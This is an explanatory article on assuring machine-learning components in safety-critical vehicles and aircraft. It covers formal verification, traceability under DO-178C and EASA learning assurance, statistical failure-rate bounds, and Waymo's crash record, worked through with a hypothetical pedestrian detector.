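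The tools also contain bugs. In the competition's 2026 main track, the organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. They do not say how many of these were the dangerous kind, a false claim that a property held. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. A clean competition record is encouraging, but it is evidence from testing, and verification is meant to provide stronger evidence than testing does.

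False proofs are difficult to detect when nobody knows the right answer. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, while the next-best tool proved 123. ACT may have a better method, but the benchmark's creators had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, so a tool that reports false proofs could easily get a perfect score. ACT also gave seven wrong answers on a different benchmark. Other benchmarks include questions with known answers or hidden counterexamples to catch such errors.

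A better safeguard is for the tool to write out its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check each step. An assessor would then have to trust only the checker. Katz and colleagues planned this in 2017, and the competition's organisers describe it as a long-term goal.

For a network with few inputs, engineers can avoid both rounding errors and complicated tools by running the deployed software on every possible input. The system first rounds each input to one of a limited number of values, as in Bak and Tran's method, so the list of inputs is finite. This works for any type of network and checks the output it produces on the actual computer. It is infeasible for a camera, because with 500,000 pixel values and 256 levels for each, the number of possible images has about 1.2 million digits.

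## The case for traceability from requirement and data to deployed model

A proof about a neural network applies to one exact set of weights. If engineers retrain the network, the proof no longer covers it, even if the new version has the same name and design. Miss rates and calibration results also apply to one version of a model, and they depend on the test data and conditions. Supporters of traceability therefore argue that a number or a proof is worthless if nobody can show which model, data and conditions it refers to.

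Suppose a manufacturer reports that the pedestrian detector missed nobody in 400,000 recorded conflicts, which would be enough to support the limit of one miss in 100,000. An assessor would still want to know whether the cars on sale run the tested version, whether the detector was trained on any of those conflicts, and how many of them happened in rain. The answers have to come from records that the developers made as they worked.

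### Two-way tracing in aviation software

Developers who follow DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, record links from each stage of their work to the next. For a conventional braking controller built to the same rules, developers might start from a system requirement to brake when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away. They would derive a software requirement to compute the time to collision, then more detailed ones, such as what to do when the closing speed is zero. They would link each detailed requirement to the code that implements it. They would also link the requirements to tests, and the tests to their results.

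An engineer can follow these links in both directions. Tracing from requirements to code and tests reveals requirements that nobody implemented or tested, while tracing back from the code finds any that serves no stated purpose and might do something unwanted in flight. Some detailed requirements, such as reading a sensor every 20 milliseconds, have no parent requirement. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and developers must report them to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

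Developers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. If the tests never reach some part of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, developers must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

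### Weights that trace to no requirement

The program that runs a neural network can easily meet these rules. It is fairly short code that multiplies, adds and applies functions such as ReLU, and each line can be traced to a requirement. But the network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which the program reads in as data. People cannot interpret these numbers, so engineers can make few direct links between them and the requirements, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

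The two-input network from the discussion of proofs shows the difficulty. It computes the difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$, ignoring the sign. Another way to write the same function is

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 2x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ReLU}(2x_2 - 2x_1).$$

Every weight has changed, but the output is the same for every input. A requirement on the output therefore doesn't determine any one weight, and a reviewer cannot judge whether a weight of 2 is correct. In this small network, an engineer can at least see that each ReLU handles one ordering of the inputs. A detector has millions of weights, and most affect its response to both pedestrians and empty roads.

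Structural coverage also becomes uninformative for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can reach 100% coverage because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. The only decision in a ReLU is whether its input is negative, and one image will usually produce both outcomes somewhere in the network. A photograph of an empty road could therefore satisfy even the level A rule for this code without testing whether the network can detect a pedestrian.

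### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

In learning assurance, developers link a requirement to a dataset, the dataset to a training run, and the training run to a complete model. These coarser links replace the missing links between requirements and lines of code.

EASA arranges this work as a W. Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through tests of increasingly large parts. The W joins two Vs. In the first, developers use the requirements to prepare data, then train a model and verify it. In the second, they convert the trained model into software for the target computer and test it against the requirements. Parts that involve no learning still follow the ordinary V in parallel.

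EASA still wants developers to report derived requirements to the safety assessors in this process. Suppose a team halves the size of the camera images so that the detector runs fast enough. The smaller size doesn't come from any higher-level requirement, but it reduces a distant pedestrian from 24 pixels tall to 12.

### From operating conditions to data

Traceability begins with the conditions in which the car will drive. EASA asks developers to list the parameters of the component's operational design domain and, where they can, trace each one to the operational domain of the whole system. A range of image brightness, for example, might trace to "daytime driving". Other parameters, such as blur from a vibrating camera, may apply only to the component. The developers then write requirements for the data's origin, resolution, labelling, completeness and match to operating conditions.

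Werner and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), found that EASA's guidance left developers with little help in getting from operating conditions to these requirements. They propose five steps, each of which produces a document for the next:

1. Describe the users, their tasks and typical scenarios, including some outside the system's limits.
2. Set out the operating conditions of the whole system in a table.
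3. Break the system into functions and decide which ones the AI component will perform.
4. Define the component's own operational design domain, with the range and distribution of each parameter.
5. Use that domain to guide the design of the component, especially the choice of inputs.

Werner and colleagues tried their framework on PYCASX, a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its tables, much like the ACAS Xu prototype. The resulting description of operating conditions was more detailed than others for the same problem. This suggests that developers can use the method, though a more detailed description does not by itself make a network safer. Werner and colleagues state that the framework meets only some of EASA's objectives and is not enough for a complete assurance case.

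EASA suggests checking whether a dataset is complete by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the examples in each. With five bands of light, three of rain, five of distance and eight directions of movement, the pedestrian detector has 600 boxes. A dataset of 60,000 images would average 100 images per box, but a count might reveal only three images for heavy rain at dusk.

The count would not reveal that the unfamiliar wheelchair is missing, because none of the four parameters describes how a person gets around. A fifth parameter with six values would reveal it, but would increase the number of boxes to 3,600 and cut the average to about 17 images per box. Someone also has to think of adding that parameter, and EASA acknowledges that judging completeness usually takes extensive work by experts.

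### Dataset versions, labels and training settings

EASA wants every dataset to be unambiguously linked to its source data, including the versions in between, and every operation on the data to be reproducible. Cleaning a dataset can remove the very cases that matter for safety. Suppose a team deletes every labelled pedestrian whose outline is less than 1.5 times as tall as it is wide, assuming the labels are mistakes. A person in a wheelchair, seen from the side, could easily fall below that ratio. Only the dataset's history would show that the team had removed wheelchair users this way.

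Labels also need a record of how they were made. If labellers followed an instruction to mark "people on foot", they might have left wheelchair users unmarked, and training would then teach the network to ignore wheelchair users. If the test images were labelled by the same rule, ignoring a wheelchair user would count as correct. EASA expects developers to write and review the labelling rules themselves and to set quality requirements for any outside firm that does the labelling.

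For safety-related uses, the test data must share no data points with the training data. This rule is weak for video if each image counts as a separate data point, because successive images are very similar. If the records show which encounter each image came from, an assessor can check that all images of one pedestrian are in the same set.

The training record covers the network's design, the loss function, the method for choosing the initial weights, the learning algorithm's settings, and the hardware and software used. If developers want credit for the training environment on the grounds that it reliably produces a good model, they have to qualify it for that purpose. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA would prefer that developers rely on the training environment as little as possible and concentrate on the fixed model that goes into service.

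### Checking the deployed model against the trained one

The model in a car is rarely an exact copy of the trained model. To save memory and time, engineers often store each weight as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number. If the integers represent steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.12. The car's hardware may also shrink camera images by a different method from the training software, which could blur a distant pedestrian. EASA requires developers to document such changes and show that they do not degrade the model's behaviour.

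The trained and converted models can miss different cases even when their overall miss rates match, so comparing those rates is not enough. Suppose each model misses 30 of the same 10,000 test conflicts, but only 20 of those misses are shared. The conversion has then fixed ten misses and created ten new ones, which a case-by-case comparison would find. Even if the two models agreed on 100,000 independent conflicts, their true rate of disagreement could be as high as $3 \times 10^{-5}$ at 95% confidence, three times the detector's limit.

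Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers can make this check only after assembling the component in its wider system or software, not on individual pieces of software or hardware. If a supplier later replaces the chip, the manufacturer must work out which earlier checks to repeat.

### What the car should record

EASA treats recording as a requirement to write at the start of development. A useful log for the detector would record the model version, the model's scores, the camera images and the braking commands. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from a US research centre for systems engineering, recommends also treating alerts, fallbacks and the disabling of a model as traceable, auditable parts of the system. An investigator could then see whether a monitor raised an alert and how the car responded. The European Union's AI Act also requires record-keeping for high-risk systems.

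Storage limits what a car can keep. At ten images a second and 500,000 bytes each, uncompressed images fill 18 gigabytes an hour. The car could instead keep only the last 30 seconds, which takes 150 megabytes, and save them permanently when an airbag fires or the driver brakes hard. The detector can't trigger a save when it misses a pedestrian, because it outputs nothing for that pedestrian. If the pedestrian jumps clear and nobody brakes, the images showing the near miss are lost.

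### York's AMLAS method

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, the team writes part of an argument that the machine learning component is safe enough and attaches the evidence. For example, the team might claim that the training data are sufficient and support this with the data requirements, the reasons for them and the results of checks. These arguments go into the safety case for the whole system.

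EASA sets objectives and adjusts them to the assurance level, which makes it easier for an assessor to see whether something is missing. AMLAS requires more explicit reasoning about why the evidence is enough, but a persuasive argument can still rest on a weak dataset. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS for SMIRK and published the resulting safety case.

*Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared AMLAS and several other documents with the learning assurance objectives in a draft aviation standard. Only three of the documents covered more than half the objectives. The comparison used the draft's own list of objectives, so a document's low coverage may reflect a different purpose as much as a gap. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the standard's developers drew on AMLAS.

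### One missed pedestrian

Suppose that the hypothetical car hits the person in the unfamiliar wheelchair, and that the airbag saves the last 30 seconds of images. With good records, the investigation might go like this:

1. The investigator retrieves the exact model named in the log and runs it on the saved images. The person is clearly visible, and the model gives the same low score as it did on the road. This makes a camera fault or a computing error in the car unlikely.
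2. She runs the original trained model on the same images. Its score is also low, so the conversion to 8-bit weights did not cause the miss.
3. The training record leads her to version 14 of the dataset, which has no wheelchairs of this kind.
4. The source recordings had 40. The filter for oddly shaped outlines removed all of them in version 9, and the record includes the date, the author and the reason.
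5. The system requirement covers pedestrians of any appearance, but no data requirement mentions wheelchairs. Nobody had a rule that the filter would have broken.

She has found a gap in the requirements and a decision that nobody checked against them. The manufacturer can correct both and search the history for other kinds of pedestrian that the filter removed.

She still doesn't know whether the filter caused the miss. Detectors often recognise objects that were absent from their training data, and this one may have failed because the wheelchair was the same colour as the road. To find out, engineers would have to restore the 40 recordings, retrain the network several times and see whether its score for the person rises consistently. The records make this experiment possible but are not a substitute for it. She also can't tell from the records which weights were responsible, or how many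 other wheelchair users the fleet has failed to detect but not hit.

### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

An investigation like this works only if nobody has swapped or edited the files. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (Pham, 2025) lists protecting the integrity of data for future audits among the special concerns of machine learning. Trung Pham is the chief adviser on machine learning at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

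A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size. Changing a single weight in the model file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The car can therefore record the hash in its log to identify its model, instead of storing a full copy.

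Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but not who made them. To show who made a file, developers can add a digital signature, which they create with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. The training computer could sign a record that links the hashes of the dataset, the code and the settings to the hash of the finished model. If someone altered the record later, the signature would no longer match. But the record could still be false when it is signed, for example if a team claims that two people checked every label when nobody did.

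An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the datasets, models and software libraries in a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software inventories, now have fields for models and datasets. If a public dataset turns out to contain thousands of wrong labels, a carmaker with such an inventory can look up which of its cars have a model trained on that dataset.

### Training runs that nobody can repeat exactly

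An assessor who repeats the training to check the records will usually get a model with a different hash, even when every record is correct. Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order. Developers can record the number that generates these random choices, but on a graphics processor the order of additions can also change from run to run, which changes the rounding. These tiny differences grow over many training steps. Software settings can force a fixed order on one type of chip, but they often slow training somewhat.

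An assessor can check the training records by repeating the training and comparing the new models' behaviour with the original's. If the original detector misses 3% of pedestrians in single test images, and five repeated runs miss between 2.8% and 3.2%, the records are probably close to what happened. If all five miss about 6%, something important is missing from the records. Models with matching rates are still not interchangeable, since each may miss different people. The manufacturer has to archive the model file itself because no set of instructions is certain to recreate it.

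Pretrained models create a larger gap. Many developers start with a network that another company has trained on millions of images, then train it further on their own images. If the supplier does not disclose its data, the chain of records begins with the hash of the supplier's file. The manufacturer can show that it used that file and what it did next, but not how the supplier labelled its images or whether any of them showed a wheelchair.

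The manufacturer's test may also be less independent than it looks. If the supplier trained on public images and the manufacturer tests on the same ones, the detector will probably perform better in the test than on the road. The manufacturer could avoid this by recording new test drives after the date of the supplier's file, so that the network cannot have been trained on them. This would not fill the gap in the records.

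### The dispute over process and product

SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, and the FAA and EASA have both commented on it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises how developers make a model rather than evaluation of the model they deploy. The concern is reasonable because two teams could follow the same steps with equal care, keep similar records, and still get detectors that perform differently. Different random starting weights could lead one detector to miss one conflict in 100,000 and the other to miss one in 20,000.

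Pham argues from an engineering perspective that a system's requirements for an item do not depend on how the developer builds it, so the verification should not either. On that view, the limit of $10^{-5}$ applies equally to a trained network and a hand-written program, and the manufacturer has to show that the finished item meets it.

Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the FAA has described in meetings with industry. The FAA expects applicants to write requirements based on these characteristics and show how the deployed system meets those requirements. The last column gives examples for the hypothetical detector.

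| Characteristic | What engineers assess | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the development data | Share of labelled images with the right answer |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Response to a pedestrian by day, and to snow if the domain excludes it |
| Expected error | Statistical size of the error in use | Estimated misses per conflict |
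| Level of confidence | How good the calculated output is, in statistical terms | Upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes slightly | Fall in the score when the image gets darker |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Images for every combination of light, rain and distance |

At an FAA meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE came close to answering the objection, though they did not mention it. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the draft standard as taking a "performance-based approach", because safety in machine learning depends on performance at set thresholds and the errors that people accept. It adds that a deployed model is software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Collins Aerospace's outline of an earlier draft (2023) lists verification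 of the trained model as a separate stage after the learning process. The standard therefore does include tests of the product, but EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) calls the draft a "Process Standard", so the FAA's reading is understandable.

In *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, the Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade group for manufacturers, calls on regulators to judge AI by its role in the whole system instead of regulating the model itself. It also opposes stricter safety requirements for AI than for conventional systems with the same risk. This position fits Pham's view that requirements should not depend on the development method, but it would put less weight on the model's properties.

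Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the term "learning assurance". Pham makes the developers of the training software responsible for learning assurance and the developers of the model responsible for its behaviour. In that sense, the detector could miss too many people even if learning assurance were flawless. EASA's definition also requires the finished component to perform at a specified level and generalise to new data, so that detector would fail.

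The better argument for process evidence is that testing becomes impractical at very low failure rates. Nobody can test an aircraft's software for the billions of flight hours needed to confirm a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour, so aviation relies on careful development for conventional programs. Those programs have been in service for decades, whereas learning assurance has almost no service history. For the pedestrian detector, the FAA is right to put the finished model first, since careful records do not lower a high miss rate. But four of its six characteristics (precision, expected error, confidence and completeness) depend directly on the data that engineers use to assess them. If images of the same pedestrians are in both the training set and the test set, even a measured miss rate of zero may show only that the network has memorised them.

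## The case for measured failure rates

Of the characteristics on the FAA's list, reliability engineers put expected error and level of confidence first. They judge the detector by how often it fails in use, whatever is inside it. An assessor can count failures without an explanation of the model, and can apply the same measure to a human driver, whose brain nobody can verify. The count also includes failures from causes nobody anticipated, such as the unfamiliar wheelchair, if the test runs long enough for them to occur.

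That proviso is hard to meet, because a component good enough for the road fails so rarely that a test of ordinary length produces almost no failures to count.

### The rule of three

Suppose the detector gets through $n$ conflicts without a miss. If its true miss rate is $p$ and the conflicts are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. An assessor who wants 95% confidence rules out every value of $p$ that would have given such a clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest value that remains satisfies

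$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the upper limit on $p$ is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The detector therefore needs about 300,000 conflicts without a miss to support the limit of $10^{-5}$. At one conflict per 100 hours, that takes 30 million hours of ordinary driving. A single car running day and night would need about 3,400 years, and a fleet of 1,000 cars about three and a half. A miss makes the test longer. With one miss, the detector needs about 474,000 conflicts in total, and with two, about 630,000.

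Detectors that meet the requirement often fail this test. A detector with a miss rate of half the limit has only a 22% chance of handling 300,000 conflicts without a miss. Even one with a miss rate of a tenth of the limit fails about a quarter of the time. A manufacturer therefore has to beat the requirement by a wide margin or plan a longer test that allows for a few misses.

The 95% means that if the miss rate were above the limit, a test of this length would have revealed a miss at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this detector meets the limit, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

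### Rates that nobody can test

Under the rule of three, showing that a system meets aviation's limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour takes 3 billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that such long test times make it infeasible to measure the reliability of life-critical software. They also considered two ways around the problem. Reliability-growth models extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers fix bugs, but following the trend down to such low rates also takes far too long. Separately written versions of a program could in theory reach the target together if they failed independently, but engineers would need an equally infeasible test to show that independence.

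Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a Bayesian argument. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate $\lambda$, treats all values as equally plausible, and then watches the program run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. The chance that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$\int_0^\infty t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

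For $t = t_0$ this is one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand, but are far too few to justify expecting a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good development practice, and concluded that it could not make up the difference.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to driving in 2016, when the US road death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires observing nearly a hundred deaths.

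These arguments apply only to very low failure rates. No test programme could accumulate the hypothetical detector's 30 million hours before launch. A large fleet could accumulate them in service, but the public would be sharing the road with the cars before the measurement was complete.

### Starting from what is already known

The rule of three does not use anything the assessor knew before the test. Conservative Bayesian inference uses some of that knowledge without requiring a complete prior, which is a probability for every possible failure rate. The assessor states only what the evidence justifies, for example 90% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than one in a million. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the least favourable one.

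Let $a$ be the assessor's initial confidence that the miss rate is at most an engineering target $p_1$, and let $b$ be the higher limit that the assessor wants to claim. After $n$ conflicts without a miss, the worst-case confidence that the miss rate is at most $b$ is

$$\frac{a(1-p_1)^n}{a(1-p_1)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}.$$

Under the least favourable prior, the detector either just meets its target or is very slightly worse than $b$. A clean record is as unlikely as it can be for a good detector in the first case, and as likely as it can be for a bad detector in the second.

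With $p_1 = 10^{-6}$ and $b = 10^{-5}$ for the pedestrian detector, an assessor who starts at 90% confidence needs about 83,000 conflicts without a miss to reach 95%, a little over a quarter of the number required by the rule of three. An assessor who starts at 80% needs about 173,000, and one who starts at 50% needs about 327,000. The last figure is more than the rule of three requires, although the 95% here is the probability that the detector is good enough.

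The saving depends on whether the 90% is justified. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, suggest that assessors base it on independent tests, the rigour of development and experience with similar systems. Evidence from traceability and formal verification can therefore contribute to a numerical argument. They also recommend formal procedures for eliciting expert judgement, like those used in American studies of nuclear risk. These procedures make the judgement transparent and less prone to bias, but Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that there is no objectively correct number. If experts could defend either 80% or 90%, an assessor should do the calculation with both.

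### When a record omits the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with data that record a failure but not its type. Their example is a monitor inside a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a miss). The assessor starts with 90% confidence that the combined rate of these failures is at most about one in ten billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a somewhat higher limit.

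They prove four theorems, which cover records with and without the type of failure. For each kind of record, the assessor may know a minimum rate for failures overall or a separate minimum for each type. As long as the monitor never fails, all four theorems require the same number of decisions. After one failure, they differ enormously:

- If the record omits the type, confidence returns to 95% after roughly ten billion more correct decisions, for a monitor that had already made about 900 billion.
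- If the record includes the type and each type has a minimum rate (they use $10^{-15}$), the same monitor needs about ten trillion more.
- If the record includes the type but only the overall rate has a minimum, confidence falls to zero and no amount of further success restores it.

Knowing whether each failure was a miss or a false alarm can make the assessor more pessimistic. Without a minimum rate for misses, a sceptic could believe that a good monitor never misses anything and fails only through false alarms. To that sceptic, a single miss proves that the monitor is not good. An assessor who sees only "one failure" cannot conclude this, because the failure might have been a false alarm. A calculation that ignores the types can therefore be dangerously optimistic even though each step is conservative. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to calculate the confidence for every possible mix of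 types and report the lowest. For two failures, the possible mixes are two misses, two false alarms or one of each.

Finding out the type can be a lot of work. A miss is obvious when the monitor allows a manoeuvre and a collision follows. But if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened otherwise, usually by simulating the seconds after the decision and guessing how other people would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad's theorems assume that these judgements are correct.

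They also repeated the failure-free analysis for an assessor who thinks that successive decisions might not be independent. The worst-case confidence at first rises with the number of successes, but later falls and eventually approaches zero. A very long run without failure may mean that the monitor is excellent, but it may also mean that conditions stayed easy. A thousand hours on the same dry road are much weaker evidence than a thousand hours on different roads in different weather.

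### Generalisation bounds and objective LM-04

A generalisation bound is an upper limit, with a stated confidence, on a model's average error on new data from the same source. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA says applicants "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" (objective LM-04) and check those bounds against the test data (objective LM-14).

The best bounds come from test data that played no part in training. If a detector makes no error on 10,000 independent test cases, the exact binomial calculation, which is the rule of three again, limits its error rate to 0.03% with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a common tool in learning theory, gives

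$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2%, which is forty times higher. Both limits are correct. Hoeffding's formula has to cover error rates near 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample, and it takes no advantage of the small variation at low rates. To establish a limit of $10^{-5}$ it would require 15 billion cases, compared with 300,000 for the exact calculation.

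A test set also gives weaker evidence if engineers use it repeatedly. If they test 100 versions of a detector and keep one that makes no errors, that version may have passed by luck. Accounting for all 100 tests raises the limit from $3/n$ to $(3 + \ln 100)/n$, or about $7.6/n$. Cima and colleagues warn that engineers must carefully control how they evaluate multiple models on the test set to keep their guarantees valid.

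Training data have the same weakness in extreme form, because training selects one network from a vast number of possible ones precisely for its low error on those data. Let $M$ be the number of networks that training could have produced. The chance that any network with an error rate above $p$ makes no errors on $n$ training images is at most $M(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3 + \ln M}{n}.$$

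A network with a million 8-bit weights has $M = 256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions, so $\ln M$ is about 5.5 million. Even with no errors on 10 million training images, the upper limit on the failure rate is 55%. Lowering the limit to $10^{-5}$ would take about 550 billion images.

EASA's paper includes a classic bound that replaces the number of networks with a measure of flexibility. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, $d$, is the largest number of inputs that a network design could label in every possible way. With confidence $1-\delta$, the gap between the error on $n$ training cases and the error on new ones is below

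$$\sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

If $d$ is a million, 100 million training images still allow a gap of 23 percentage points. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data. Until tighter bounds are available, it lets applicants rely on bounds from the testing phase, which require a large test set in addition to the training set.

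PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") are the most promising route to sharper limits. Engineers choose a probability distribution $P$ over the network's weights before they see the data, and training produces another distribution, $Q$. If networks drawn from $Q$ make no errors on $n$ training cases, then with confidence $1-\delta$ their average error on new cases is at most

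$$\frac{\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}.$$

The KL term measures how far training moved the distribution. It is a much fairer penalty than $\ln M$ because it stays small when training changes the network only slightly, however many networks training could have produced.

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to obtain error limits of 16% to 22% for networks that read handwritten digits and had a true error near 3%. Later researchers used part of the training data to choose $P$ and reduced the limit for digits to about 1.5%. The limits are much looser for small colour photographs. Even if training changed nothing and the KL term were zero, 60,000 images would give a limit of about 0.015%, which is 15 times the detector's allowance. A PAC-Bayes bound saves the engineers from collecting a separate test set, but even at its tightest it needs hundreds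 of thousands of independent cases.

EASA commissioned a two-year project to test whether applicants could meet such objectives. The final report, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), describes trials on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu). Some bounds were precise for networks of moderate size, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. The project also found that several measures in the literature are misleading, since some that should predict good generalisation correlate with worse generalisation.

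Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation, conformal prediction and an analysis of the errors. They ask, for instance, how the 5% of errors are distributed when a model is 95% accurate, which a bound on the average doesn't show. For a large camera network, LM-04 therefore amounts to testing on independent data, and the size of the test set determines the strength of the claim.

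### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's robotaxis provide the largest published record of cars driving without a human at the wheel. The record counts crashes of the whole vehicle, so it covers failures in any part, including the cameras, software and brakes. Understanding AI, a newsletter, examined 45 of the company's most serious crashes over a period of months. The one that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off, which no one could have predicted from evidence about the neural networks.

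The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, calculated human benchmarks from police-reported crashes and the distances people drive, and divided crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, Kusano's team found 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark.

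Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims against Waymo's cars over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Because Waymo's cars are newer than most, the team also compared them with recent models that have modern driver-assistance systems, and the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

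Waymo's own summaries are more recent but have not been through journal review in this form. The latest covers more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse, regardless of who was at fault.

The uncertainty depends on the number of crashes, not the number of miles. In their first 96 million miles, Waymo's cars had 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with the 159 that Waymo estimated for human drivers. Random variation in a count of 34 gives a 95% interval of roughly 24 to 48, so the 79% reduction could be anywhere from 70% to 85%. For crashes causing serious injuries or worse, Waymo gives rates of 0.01 per million miles for its cars and 0.21 for human drivers. Over 270 million miles, that is about 3 crashes instead of 57, and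 the same calculation gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%. Neither interval includes the uncertainty in the human figures.

The human figure is probably the weakest part of the comparison. Drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police, whereas operators of self-driving cars have to report theirs to the federal authorities. Kusano's team corrected for this, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses a range of assumptions about which crashes would reach the police. The comparison is less open to dispute for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries. The cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, as analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out, so the results are weak evidence about safety on rural roads.

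Waymo's employees chose which outcomes to measure and built the benchmarks, which is a reason for caution. However, the crash reports go to a federal agency, so outsiders can check much of the work. Only a very large error in the benchmark could turn a ratio of 20 to 1 into no improvement.

The headline figure combines deaths with serious injuries, and the miles are too few to estimate deaths separately with any reliability. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the upper limit on their death rate would only just match the human rate. With a single death, the limit would rise to about 1.8 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths from a fleet with so few serious crashes, but this is an inference from one kind of crash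 to another. A rare software fault that could kill several people at once might not have caused any crashes yet.

The record also shows how demanding the hypothetical car's target of $10^{-7}$ per hour is. If Waymo's cars average 15 miles per hour, 270 million miles take 18 million hours. The target requires 30 million hours, so even a perfect record of braking for pedestrians over those miles would fall short. And the miles can be added together only if the software hasn't changed in ways that matter.

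### Rare events in simulation

Engineers can produce rare events far more often in a simulator than on the road. The standard technique is importance sampling, which oversamples dangerous situations and then reweights the results to correct for it. If a situation makes up a share $w$ of real conflicts and a share $v$ of simulated ones, each simulated failure in that situation counts as $w/v$ of a failure.

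Take the detector that misses one conflict in a thousand in heavy rain and one in a million otherwise, where 1% of conflicts happen in heavy rain. In 100,000 conflicts in their natural proportions, engineers would expect about one miss. If they simulate heavy rain in half of the conflicts instead, they should see about 50 misses in the rain. Each counts as $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, so the estimate from rain is

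$$\frac{50 \times 0.02}{100{,}000} = 10^{-5},$$

which is correct. Seeing 50 misses without this technique would take about 4.5 million conflicts.

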